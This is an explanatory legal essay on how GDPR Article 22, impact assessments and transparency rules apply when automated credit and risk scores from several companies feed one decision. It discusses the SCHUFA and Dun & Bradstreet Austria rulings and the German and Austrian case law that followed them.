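# GDPR Article 22 and data protection impact assessments when AI systems interact across organisations

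## What the GDPR asks of each controller

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation*, or GDPR, governs how organisations in the EU, and many outside it, handle information about people. EU legislators adopted it on 27 April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018, when it replaced a 1995 directive. It covers almost any automated use of data about an identifiable person, from a shop's mailing list to a bank's lending model.

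Two GDPR provisions matter most for artificial intelligence (AI). Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, if those decisions have serious effects. Article 35 requires an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Articles 13, 14 and 15 also require organisations to tell people what happens to their data. All of these duties fall on the organisation responsible for a given use of data. However, AI systems increasingly work in chains. For example, one company's model scores a person, another company's system acts on the score, and a third company may supply data to both. Whether the duties still work in such a chain depends on who counts as responsible for what, and the GDPR has its own terms for these roles.

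### A bank and its suppliers

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. She is the data subject, the identifiable person the data is about. Article 4(7) defines a controller as the body that "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of the processing. The bank is the controller because it decides why to process her data (to choose whom to lend to) and how. "Processing" is a broad term that includes collecting, storing, consulting, combining, passing on and deleting data.

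The bank keeps its loan applications on the servers of a hosting company, which is a processor because it handles them only on the bank's instructions. Under Article 28, the two need a contract, the hosting company needs the bank's written authorisation before it brings in a subcontractor, and it must help the bank with any impact assessment as far as its own information allows. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, describe the result as protections that follow the data, because companies have to vet their suppliers and bind them by contract. If the hosting company began to mine the applications for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that activity, even if the contract called it a processor.

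The bank also buys a score from a credit reference agency. The agency is a controller in its own right because it gathers payment histories for its own database, works out its own formula and sells scores to many lenders, without instructions from anyone. The bank is a separate controller for whatever it does with the score.

If the bank and a furniture chain design a pay-later scheme together and jointly decide which data to collect at the till and for what purpose, they are joint controllers under Article 26. They must agree which of them informs customers and which answers requests, and they must make the essence of that agreement available. A customer can still enforce her rights against either one. It is harder to determine how much shared influence makes two organisations joint controllers, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on this several times.

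The GDPR assigns roles by activity, so one company can have several. The hosting company is a processor for the bank's loan files and a controller for its own payroll.

### Article 22, element by element

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to the French data protection law of 6 January 1978, under which no court decision involving an assessment of human behaviour could rest solely on automated processing. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive turned this into a general right not to be subject to automated individual decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR kept this right and added an explicit reference to profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal aspects, such as their reliability or economic situation. Few companies complied with the directive because its fines were so small, according to Hoofnagle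 and colleagues. Much of what surprised businesses in 2018 was already law, but the GDPR had raised the penalties.

Article 22(1) currently gives the data subject the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly" affects her. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) give the fullest official interpretation of that wording. The Working Party brought together the national data protection regulators, which the GDPR calls supervisory authorities. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines on the day the GDPR began to apply.

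Article 22 applies only where there is a decision, a term the GDPR does not define. The guidelines use examples to distinguish decisions from profiling. A data broker that sorts people into marketing segments is profiling them, perhaps without deciding anything about them. An authority that issues speeding fines purely on camera evidence is making decisions, but not necessarily profiling. The credit agency is harder to classify. It only supplies a score, but if the bank's software rejects everyone below a threshold, the score determines the outcome. The SCHUFA case, named after a German credit agency, concerned whether such a score is itself a decision.

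Article 22 also requires the decision to be solely automated. The Article 29 Working Party contrasts two loan procedures. In one, an employee decides after reading a profile that software produced. In the other, an algorithm decides and the system delivers the answer before any person has made a meaningful assessment. Only the second falls under Article 22. A controller cannot avoid the rule by adding a person to the process in name only, because oversight has to be more than "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

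This test probably matters more in practice than any other part of Article 22, and it is hard to apply from outside. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives several reasons why people rubber-stamp a computer's recommendations. They may lack the time, context or skill to judge the individual case, the recommendation may seem rational or infallible, and following it lets them shed some responsibility. All of this can be true of a reviewer with full formal authority. The guidelines set no minimum time per file and no share of recommendations that reviewers should overturn, so a regulator has to find out what reviewers actually do. The Working Party does expect the controller to record the degree and stage of human involvement in its DPIA, which gives the regulator at least a document to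 compare with practice.

Article 22 also requires that the decision have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Legal effects are easier to identify, and include a cancelled contract, a refused child or housing benefit, or a denial of citizenship. For similarly significant effects, recital 71 of the GDPR gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The Article 29 Working Party adds decisions on access to health services and education. It considers whether a decision can significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Most targeted advertising does not have such an effect, but repeatedly showing adverts for high-interest loans to someone known to be in financial trouble might.

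The threshold applies to "a decision", in the singular, which matters when several organisations are involved. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that many small decisions can together have large effects, for example when price discrimination leaves some groups consistently paying more. If ten sellers each add a little to the price a person sees, quite possibly none of them has taken a decision that reaches the threshold, however large the total increase.

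### Exceptions and safeguards

Where a decision does meet all the conditions, Article 22(2) allows it in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the data subject has given explicit consent.

In its guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party reads "necessary" narrowly. Automation is not necessary if the controller could reach the same goal by an effective and less intrusive method. The Working Party accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may have to use software for the initial sift. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as examples of legal authorisation. A company's "legitimate interests", a common legal basis for other processing, are not among the exceptions. For sensitive data such as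 health or ethnic origin, Article 22(4) allows solely automated decisions only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest grounded in law, with safeguards in both cases.

A controller that relies on contract or consent must provide the safeguards in Article 22(3), which let the person obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller", express her point of view and contest the decision. The Article 29 Working Party says the reviewer should thoroughly reassess all the relevant data, including anything new the person supplies. In the loan example, the reviewer works for the bank and can overturn the refusal, but cannot correct the agency's score or reconsider its formula. To challenge the score or formula, the applicant has to approach the agency separately and use other rights, such as the right to rectification in Article 16.

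### Prohibition or right?

Article 22(1) can be read as a right that people must invoke, which would allow a bank to let software refuse loans until an applicant objects. It can also be read as a prohibition, which would bar the bank from running such a system unless one of the exceptions applies. The difference matters most for people who never learn that a machine decided about them, since they cannot invoke the right.

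Article 22 can be read as a right that people must invoke, because it says that the data subject "shall have the right", it sits in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of the data subject, and Article 12(2) refers to the exercise of rights "under Articles 15 to 22". The Article 29 Working Party took the opposite view, that Article 22 is a general prohibition, and answered these points one by one in an annex. The same chapter contains Articles 13 and 14, which bind controllers whether or not anyone asks. The reference in Article 12(2) is consistent with a prohibition, because the safeguards in Article 22(3) are rights that people exercise. Recital 71 states that decisions of the kind Article 22 covers "should be allowed" in the listed situations, which implies that they are not allowed generally.

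The annex also contains two arguments from the structure of Article 22. The first is that an exception for explicit consent would be odd if the article were a right to object, since nobody can consent and object to the same processing. This seems the weaker argument, because people do agree to things and later change their minds. The second is that an objection would lead to human intervention, which Article 22(3) already guarantees when the contract or consent exception applies, so the exceptions would remove a right that Article 22(3) immediately restores. A defender of the invoked-right reading could reply that the exceptions would still have some effect, because a human who decides from scratch gives more than one who reviews a finished refusal. But that effect would be small, and the prohibition reading fits the whole article better.

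Unlike guidelines, rulings of the Court of Justice bind courts, and the Court supported reading Article 22 as a prohibition in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the formal name of the SCHUFA case. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies*, the judges held that credit scoring is "prohibited in principle" where lenders give the score a determining role. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change this reading, and Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) compares the Commission's proposed amendments with the existing text. The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version of the GDPR, which since 5 February 2026 has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data.

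### What people must hear, and when

The GDPR's rules on informing people depend on where the controller got their data. When the applicant fills in the bank's form, Article 13 applies, and the bank must tell her at that moment who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal basis, who will receive them, how long it will keep them, and what rights she has.

Article 14 applies to the agency because it obtained her payment history from shops and telephone companies rather than from her. The agency must give her similar information, plus the categories of data and their source, within a reasonable period and at most one month after it obtains the data. If it contacts her or discloses the data to someone else sooner, it must inform her by then. Article 14 also applies to the bank for the score it bought, and the bank must name the source. A controller need not inform someone who already has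 the information. It is also exempt if informing her would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect her interests in other ways, such as by publishing the information. Companies that hold data on millions of people they have never dealt with have an obvious reason to claim this second exemption.

Under Article 15, the data subject has to make the request herself. She can ask any controller whether it processes her data and obtain a copy, along with the recipients and any available information about the source. The controller has one month to act, which it can extend by two more for complex or numerous requests, and it normally cannot charge a fee. She could trace her data back through a chain of organisations by sending a request to each in turn.

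Articles 13, 14 and 15 contain the same clause on automated decisions. A controller that makes decisions covered by Article 22 must disclose that fact, give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences for the person. The Article 29 Working Party said controllers should explain the criteria and rationale in simple terms but need not disclose the full algorithm. It read Article 15 as a right to general information about how decisions are made, not to an explanation of each decision. The Court of Justice has since ruled on the scope of that duty.

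In its guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party gives the example of a lender that rejects a loan application because of a credit score. It expects the lender to explain the score and the rationale behind it, whether the lender calculated the score itself or bought it from an agency. This is reasonable from the applicant's side, but it assumes that the lender knows how the score was calculated. An agency acting as the lender's processor would have to assist it under Article 28, but an agency acting as an independent controller has no such duty. Articles 13 to 15 require that agency to inform the data subject, not its customers.

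### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires a controller to assess any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms, and to do so before the processing starts. Article 35(3) names three cases in which this is always so:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, as a basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
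- large-scale processing of sensitive data or of data on criminal convictions;
- large-scale systematic monitoring of places open to the public.

The DPIA requirement for automated evaluation covers most AI systems that evaluate people. It is broader than Article 22 because it omits the word "solely". A bank whose staff genuinely weigh every score therefore falls outside Article 22 but must still carry out a DPIA.

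The list is open-ended, and supervisory authorities publish their own lists of further cases. For other cases, the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) give nine criteria: scoring, automated decisions with serious effects, systematic monitoring, sensitive data, large scale, the matching or combining of datasets, vulnerable people, new technology, and processing that itself keeps people from a right, a service or a contract. Meeting two of these is usually enough to require an assessment. As an example of the last, the guidelines describe a bank that checks its customers against a credit reference database. They also list a national credit rating database as likely to need a DPIA. So in the loan example, the bank and the agency would each write a DPIA about their own operations.

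Article 35(7) sets the minimum contents of the document:

- a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to data subjects;
- the measures planned to address those risks and to demonstrate compliance.

The controller must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and, "where appropriate", the views of data subjects. It must review the assessment when the risk changes. It can have someone else write the assessment but remains accountable for it, and it has no duty to publish it. A controller that skips a required DPIA, or does it badly, can be fined up to 10 million euros or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

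A DPIA takes the perspective of the people at risk, unlike most corporate risk management, which protects the company. The Article 29 Working Party insists on this perspective and counts discrimination and lost freedoms among the possible harms. Its checklist for an acceptable DPIA is narrower in practice, because the events it names are all security failures: illegitimate access to data, undesired modification of data and disappearance of data. A controller that follows the checklist mechanically could miss a harm that arises when accurate data are shared as intended and another organisation acts on them.

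If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot sufficiently reduce, Article 36 requires prior consultation, in which the controller must submit the full DPIA to its supervisory authority before processing starts. If the authority thinks the planned processing would break the GDPR, it has eight weeks to give written advice, with a possible extension of six, and can also use its other powers, including banning the processing. Consultation depends on the controller's own finding, so the regulator will not learn through it of a risk that the controller did not see or did not regard as its own.

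| Duty | Who owes it | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform about data collected from the person (Art. 13) | Controller that collects them | At the time of collection | Data subject |
| Inform about data obtained elsewhere (Art. 14) | Controller that obtains them | Within one month; sooner on first contact or disclosure | Data subject |
| Give access (Art. 15) | Any controller that processes her data | Within one month of a request; up to two more if complex | Data subject |
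| Offer human review (Art. 22(3)) | Controller that relies on contract or consent for a solely automated decision | On request | Data subject |
| Write a DPIA (Art. 35) | Controller that plans high-risk processing | Before processing; review when the risk changes | Supervisory authority, on request or in prior consultation |
| Consult (Art. 36) | Controller whose DPIA shows high remaining risk | Before processing | Supervisory authority |

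Each of these duties falls on a controller and concerns that controller's own processing, though some provisions involve other organisations. Under Article 19, a controller that corrects or erases data must tell each recipient to whom it disclosed them, unless that proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort. One DPIA may cover a set of similar operations. The Article 29 Working Party also advises controllers that rely on legitimate interests to consider the future use or combination of profiles, but does not specify whether that includes use by other organisations. None of this clearly requires anyone to examine a whole chain. The agency can assess its own scoring honestly and completely, and the bank its own lending, but if the applicant's harm comes from the way the two systems work together, it is unclear which controller has to look for it.

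## SCHUFA: a credit score made by one company and used by another

SCHUFA is a private German credit agency, like the one in the loan example. It collects data from more than 10,000 companies, including banks, insurers and mobile phone providers. People in Germany need its report to rent a flat, open a bank account or take out a loan, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. SCHUFA also sells scores that forecast how likely someone is to do something, such as repay a loan. To calculate a score, it groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did.

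On 7 December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA can make an automated decision by producing a credit score, even when another company refuses the loan.

### What the applicant asked for

A woman whom the court calls OQ applied for a loan. The lender refused after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She then asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong.

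SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined in broad terms how it calculated scores. It would not disclose which elements it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts. The lender was not a party to the case, and the judgment contains no explanation from the lender.

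OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, the supervisory authority responsible for SCHUFA. The commissioner found no proof that SCHUFA had broken the scoring rules in section 31 of the *Bundesdatenschutzgesetz* (BDSG), Germany's data protection act, and rejected the complaint in June 2020. OQ challenged the rejection in the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, so the defendant was the state of Hesse, not SCHUFA. The Wiesbaden judges then asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22.

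SCHUFA's reply to OQ was typical. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary on the later German rulings, describes how banks referred rejected applicants to SCHUFA, which replied that it had only provided a non-binding probability and that the bank had decided.

### Why the score counted as a decision

The CJEU found that a score like OQ's could meet all three conditions of Article 22: a decision, sole automation and a serious effect.

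SCHUFA had not itself refused anyone credit, so it was unclear whether it had made a decision. But under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure", and the judges concluded that "decision" was broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The automation requirement was easy to establish, because nobody disputed that SCHUFA was profiling people and the Wiesbaden court's question already described the calculation as automated.

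To assess the effect on the applicant, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". From this it derived the test that a credit agency takes an automated decision by calculating a score if a third party "draws strongly" on that score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The judgment also uses "determining role", and German courts use *maßgeblich*, roughly "decisive".

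The test depends on facts about both companies, because SCHUFA automates the score and the banks' use of it produces the significant effect. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that even if bank employees took part, they followed the score for almost all credit decisions, which was enough to meet the test. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) go further in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. On their reading, a decision can count as automated even when the responsible person has formal and substantive power to decide otherwise, if the final decision rests decisively on the earlier automated one. A bank therefore cannot take the agency's score outside Article 22 simply by having an employee sign the refusal.

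The CJEU supported this reading by arguing that the alternative would leave applicants without an effective right to an explanation of the score. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, and the score was mere preparation for it, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic, because Article 15 places that duty on the company that makes the automated decision. The lender might have the duty, if its refusal was automated, but could not fulfil it because it generally does not know how the agency calculates scores. The court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and also saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by splitting scoring from refusal.

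### What changed for the agency

Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, in practice, the agency must comply with Article 22, and not just the lender. This places the duty on the company that holds the information. OQ could ask SCHUFA itself about the logic of her score, although it took further litigation to establish what such an explanation must contain. Where the agency relies on contract or consent, she can also demand that a person at the agency review the score, which a reviewer at the bank could not do. Because the ruling treats the agency as taking decisions, the agency's DPIA should also cover wrongful refusals, which it can hardly leave out as its customers' business.

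The agency also needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2), because the prohibition now applies to its scoring. The Wiesbaden court thought that only section 31 of the BDSG could authorise the scoring, but doubted that it did, because the section regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies create them. The CJEU left Wiesbaden to decide whether section 31 complies with EU law, and noted that if it does not, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of Article 22. It added that any national law authorising automated decisions must include sound statistical methods and measures against discrimination among its safeguards, and cannot override the GDPR's general conditions for lawful processing.

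The weak point of the arrangement is that the agency's legal position depends on its customers. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* observes that the effect on the applicant mainly depends on how much weight lenders give to the score. An agency can sell the same score to one bank that rejects everyone below a cut-off and to another that treats it as one factor among many. It has then taken a decision about the first bank's applicant but perhaps not about the second's, even though it did the same thing in both cases. In *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Hoffmann (2023) therefore objected that scoring companies do not control whether their own conduct is lawful. An agency could reduce the problem by asking its customers how they use scores, or by restricting cut-offs in its contracts, but it would still depend on their honesty.

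Lenders also worry about whether they may use a score that the agency had no right to calculate. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that most German legal writers think the agency's breach does not automatically make the lender's use of the score unlawful. A lender with its own legal basis can generally use the score, unless it knows that the agency acted unlawfully or is itself a joint controller for the unlawful transfer. PayTechLaw still advises lenders to check where scores come from and to record how much weight they give them.

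### How courts have applied "draws strongly"

The CJEU did not specify how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. Eleven days after the judgment, Hoffmann noted that it was unclear when a score stops being decisive and how anyone would prove it. German courts have since disagreed mainly about proof.

Several regional courts (*Landgerichte*, or LG) required little proof from applicants that the score had decisively influenced a decision. PayTechLaw describes two of these rulings. In May 2024 the Leipzig court held that an abstract risk of such influence was enough, and prohibited SCHUFA from automatically calculating and forwarding scores. In March 2025 the Bamberg court inferred from the commercial use of the score and from banks' letters that the score was a determining criterion, even if not the only reason for a refusal. It awarded the claimant 1,000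 euros.

A month later, LG Bayreuth (2025) presumed that a score decisively influences the companies that pay for it, and gave SCHUFA the chance to prove otherwise. The claimant had documented specific loan refusals, some of which mentioned the score. The court thought it highly unusual for a mass-market lender to approve someone despite a negative SCHUFA result, and awarded her 3,000 euros. IamExpat reports that a court in Bremen awarded 1,000 euros to a man who could not rent a home or get insurance because of his score.

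The higher regional courts (*Oberlandesgerichte*, or OLG), which hear appeals, were much stricter. OLG Nürnberg, in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), held that a mere possibility or abstract danger that the score influenced a decision is not enough. The person has to prove that the score was decisive in her case, partly because the agency cannot see how its customers make their decisions. OLG München (2025) held that Article 22 protects people from being subject to an automated decision, not from the calculation of a score. In an appeal from Augsburg, *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025), the judges reasoned that a score no third party sees has no effect on anyone.

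The strict courts also had a substantive argument. PayTechLaw explains that German consumer credit law obliges lenders to consider income, assets and other factors, so a court cannot simply presume that the score determines the lender's decision. This argument is fairly persuasive for mortgages but weaker for small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers, where lawyers disagree about how much weight lenders must give the other factors.

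For applicants, strict proof largely recreated the problem that the CJEU had tried to solve. In 2023 the lender did not know the formula, whereas now only the lender knew how much the score had mattered. Without that information, the applicant could lose the explanation altogether, because LG München II (2025) held that an agency need not disclose its scoring logic where there is no Article 22 decision.

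OQ's own case ended better for her. Late in 2025, more than seven years after the complaint, the Wiesbaden court ruled in the case of a consumer who had been refused a loan with a score of 85.96 per cent, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The court found SCHUFA's general description insufficient and required an individual one. IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, reports that the Hesse commissioner must take action against SCHUFA but can choose how.

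In Austria, an energy supplier's customer relied on the SCHUFA judgment in a complaint against the supplier and KSV1870, the credit agency whose score it had used. The privacy organisation noyb brought the complaint for him, and the Austrian supervisory authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), ruled on it. According to datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating and transmitting scores about him for use in automated decisions unless he consents. To comply, KSV1870 has to know how its customers use its scores.

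Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), later required a link between a score and a specific decision. In April 2019, a mail-order company looked up a man's score at an outside credit agency. When customers wanted to pay by instalments or invoice, the company could check them through an agency in its own group, the outside agency or its own internal scoring. A bad result from any of these could lead its system to refuse that form of payment. A lower court ordered the outside agency to explain its logic because scores generally affect what happens next. The agency appealed, questioning whether it was enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision.

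The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed with the agency in June 2026. The lower court had not established that anyone had taken a specific decision about the man, so nobody could tell whether the score had been decisive or how the decision had affected him. The possibility of harm was not enough. This follows naturally from the CJEU's test, but the man had made his request in April 2021 and still had no final answer five years later.

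On 21 October 2026, Germany's highest civil court, the *Bundesgerichtshof*, overturned four rulings against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The right to details of the calculation depends mainly on whether a company relied decisively on the score when making its contract decision, according to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026). The Dresden appeal court had required SCHUFA to disclose its weightings almost regardless of whether a score had done any harm.

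However, the Bundesgerichtshof also made it easier to prove that a score influenced a decision. If SCHUFA transmits a score and the company refuses the contract immediately afterwards, courts presume that the score was the reason, so the applicant doesn't need the company's internal documents. Hubrig welcomes this presumption but objects that people can find out how their score was calculated only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. That criticism seems right as far as prevention is concerned, because someone who suspects an error in her score cannot use this right to find it before she applies.

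Section 37a of the BDSG, in force since 20 November 2026, is Germany's first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). PayTechLaw described the bill as an attempt to create an exception under Article 22(2)(b) and left open whether it would satisfy EU law. If section 37a does, German agencies may take scoring decisions lawfully. Courts will still need the "draws strongly" test to determine when an agency has taken such a decision.

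### Four scores and one refusal

All these cases depended on the influence of a single agency's score, but lenders can also combine several sources. Suppose the bank in the loan example buys a credit score, a fraud score, an identity check and an income estimate, each from a different company. Each company is a separate controller and returns a number from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The bank's software adds the numbers and refuses anyone with a total below 240. A typical successful applicant gets 70 from each company, or 280 in total.

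One poor result usually isn't enough for a refusal. An applicant who has a credit score of 40 but gets 70 points from each of the other companies has a total of 250 and gets the loan. Two other applicants, Anna and Maria, have mediocre results from every company.

| Applicant | Result from each company | Total | Total if one company had given her 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 | 200: refused | 220: still refused |
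| Maria | 58 | 232: refused | 244: accepted |

It seems the bank did not "draw strongly" on Anna's credit score, because it would have refused her even if the score had been normal. The same is true of each of the other three inputs. The bank assessed Maria with the same software and weights, but a normal result from any one of the four companies would have got her the loan, so each of them was decisive in that sense.

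The CJEU's reasoning does not settle which comparison is right. The court looked at how often a low score leads to refusal across all applicants. Whether to look at all applicants or a single applicant hardly matters when there is one score and a strict cut-off, but it does matter when there are four inputs. Many people with a low credit score would get a loan from this bank, so a court probably could not find that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

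Even that could change if the suppliers used overlapping data. An unpaid telephone bill might lower the credit score, look suspicious to the fraud company and reduce the income estimate. People with low credit scores would then mostly have low totals, and the bank would refuse nearly all of them, although the credit score makes up only a quarter of the total. A court might then be more likely to find that the bank draws strongly on the credit score if it looked at outcomes rather than at the bank's formula.

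If no human is involved, the bank has taken a solely automated decision, so it must tell Anna how it combined the numbers and, if it relies on contract or consent, offer her a human review. But the bank cannot explain why the fraud company gave her 50. The same gap arose in the SCHUFA case, with one credit agency instead of four companies. Each of the four could truthfully write in its DPIA that its result never decides an application alone.

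The Bundesgerichtshof's presumption does little to identify which of the four suppliers' results was decisive, because all four reach the bank seconds before the refusal. If courts applied the presumption to all four suppliers, each would have to explain its logic unless it could show that its own result was not decisive, and it would need the bank's formula to show that. Under the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's approach, Anna could at least point to a specific refusal, but she would still have to show that one particular score had decisively influenced it.

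The outcome also depends on how the bank sets up its software. If the software immediately refuses anyone who fails the identity check, the identity company is in the same position as SCHUFA for those people. PayTechLaw warns lenders that using a score as such a knock-out criterion risks triggering Article 22. A fifth company might instead combine the four results and sell the bank one overall score. If the bank follows that score, the fifth company has taken the decision. The four original suppliers then fit the CJEU's test less well, because the test concerns a third party that concludes a contract with the person, and the fifth company concludes none with Anna.

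Suppose that a loan officer at the bank sees only the total and a recommendation to refuse. The bank's refusal probably still falls under Article 22, because an officer who cannot see the four inputs has little to assess, and confirming the recommendation would hardly count as meaningful involvement. The officer's role does not bring the four suppliers under Article 22 either, because the officer relies on the total and not on any one supplier's result. If the officer saw all four results, could question Anna and often departed from the recommendation, the bank's refusal might be a human decision and fall outside Article 22. However, Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision.

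Commentators differ on how far the test reaches beyond credit agencies. Law360 reports that regulators have indicated it could extend to employment, healthcare and housing, and Hoffmann thought the reasoning might also apply to other kinds of profiling and to decisions that AI systems prepare. On this view, most AI scoring services are potentially covered, because customers buy scores to act on them. The narrower view relies on the word "strongly". PayTechLaw advises lenders to avoid meeting the test by making and documenting an overall assessment in which the score plays only a supporting role. A bank with four suppliers could argue that it has done this, at least if its assessment involves more than adding up their scores.

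The test's wording favours the narrower view for someone like Anna, because it refers to reliance on one score from one company. But the CJEU's reasons favour the broader view, since the court was concerned that separating scoring from refusal could circumvent Article 22. Splitting the scoring among four companies creates at least as great a risk, and it leaves the applicant with more formulas that the bank cannot explain. A court could treat the four inputs as one automated process and require each supplier to explain its part. That would go considerably further than SCHUFA, because it would make a company answerable for a decision on which its own score may have had little influence.

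The consumer federation vzbv has proposed two statutory changes. The first would treat credit scores as generally decisive for the companies that use them. Applicants would then not have to argue about how much a score influenced the decision, but the change would not obviously cover a fraud score or an identity check. The second would require companies that refuse a contract or offer worse terms because of a credit score to tell the consumer the score, who calculated it and what role it played. The second change would probably help Anna more if it were extended to all four inputs, because only the bank knows which results it bought and how it combined them.

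## The Austrian credit-scoring case and Uber: what one controller must explain

The SCHUFA ruling established that a credit agency may have to explain its score, but did not settle what the explanation must contain. The Court of Justice answered that question on 27 February 2025, in a dispute about an Austrian phone contract. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost 825 million euros, partly because the company had not properly told its drivers that software could block them. In both cases, the organisation that owed the explanation also had the information needed to give it.

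### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Austrian dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a ten-euro-a-month contract with a woman whom the judgment calls CK. According to an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, she was not creditworthy enough for the contract.

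CK complained to the Austrian supervisory authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had already told her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything else.

In October 2019 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Austria's Federal Administrative Court, ruled that this was not enough. CK could not tell from it how the agency had forecast her behaviour, and the agency had not properly justified withholding the rest. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. CK then asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to make the agency comply. The city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough.

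CK challenged the city's refusal before the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, the administrative court in Vienna. Its judges had to work out what exactly they were supposed to enforce, and appointed an expert, who said CK needed at least:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
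- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether its account was true.

The score that the agency disclosed to CK indicated very good credit standing, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as not creditworthy enough for payments of ten euros a month. This discrepancy led the Vienna judges to argue that if she could not check the information she was given, any controller could answer a request with false information. In February 2022 they asked the CJEU what "meaningful" requires. The CJEU paused the case until it had decided SCHUFA.

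### Between a formula and a platitude

CK is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The Court of Justice based this partly on the GDPR's wording in different languages. The Dutch version refers to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information and the Spanish to significant information, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary.

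The court gave more weight to the purpose of the right. Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view and contest an automated decision, which they cannot do effectively without knowing the reasons for it. The court therefore recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result. This goes further than the Article 29 Working Party, which read Article 15 as a right to general information, although the court agreed that a controller does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

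A controller does not meet this standard by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the complexity of a system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. CK must at least be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the agency used them.

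The court said less about explanations that are too vague, but the Austrian regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), soon addressed these in a letter of 11 March 2025 to the credit agencies' trade association. It told agencies to expect a high standard, that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and that the answer must address the individual case. It also warned that it could fine agencies that failed to answer people or to cooperate with its investigations.

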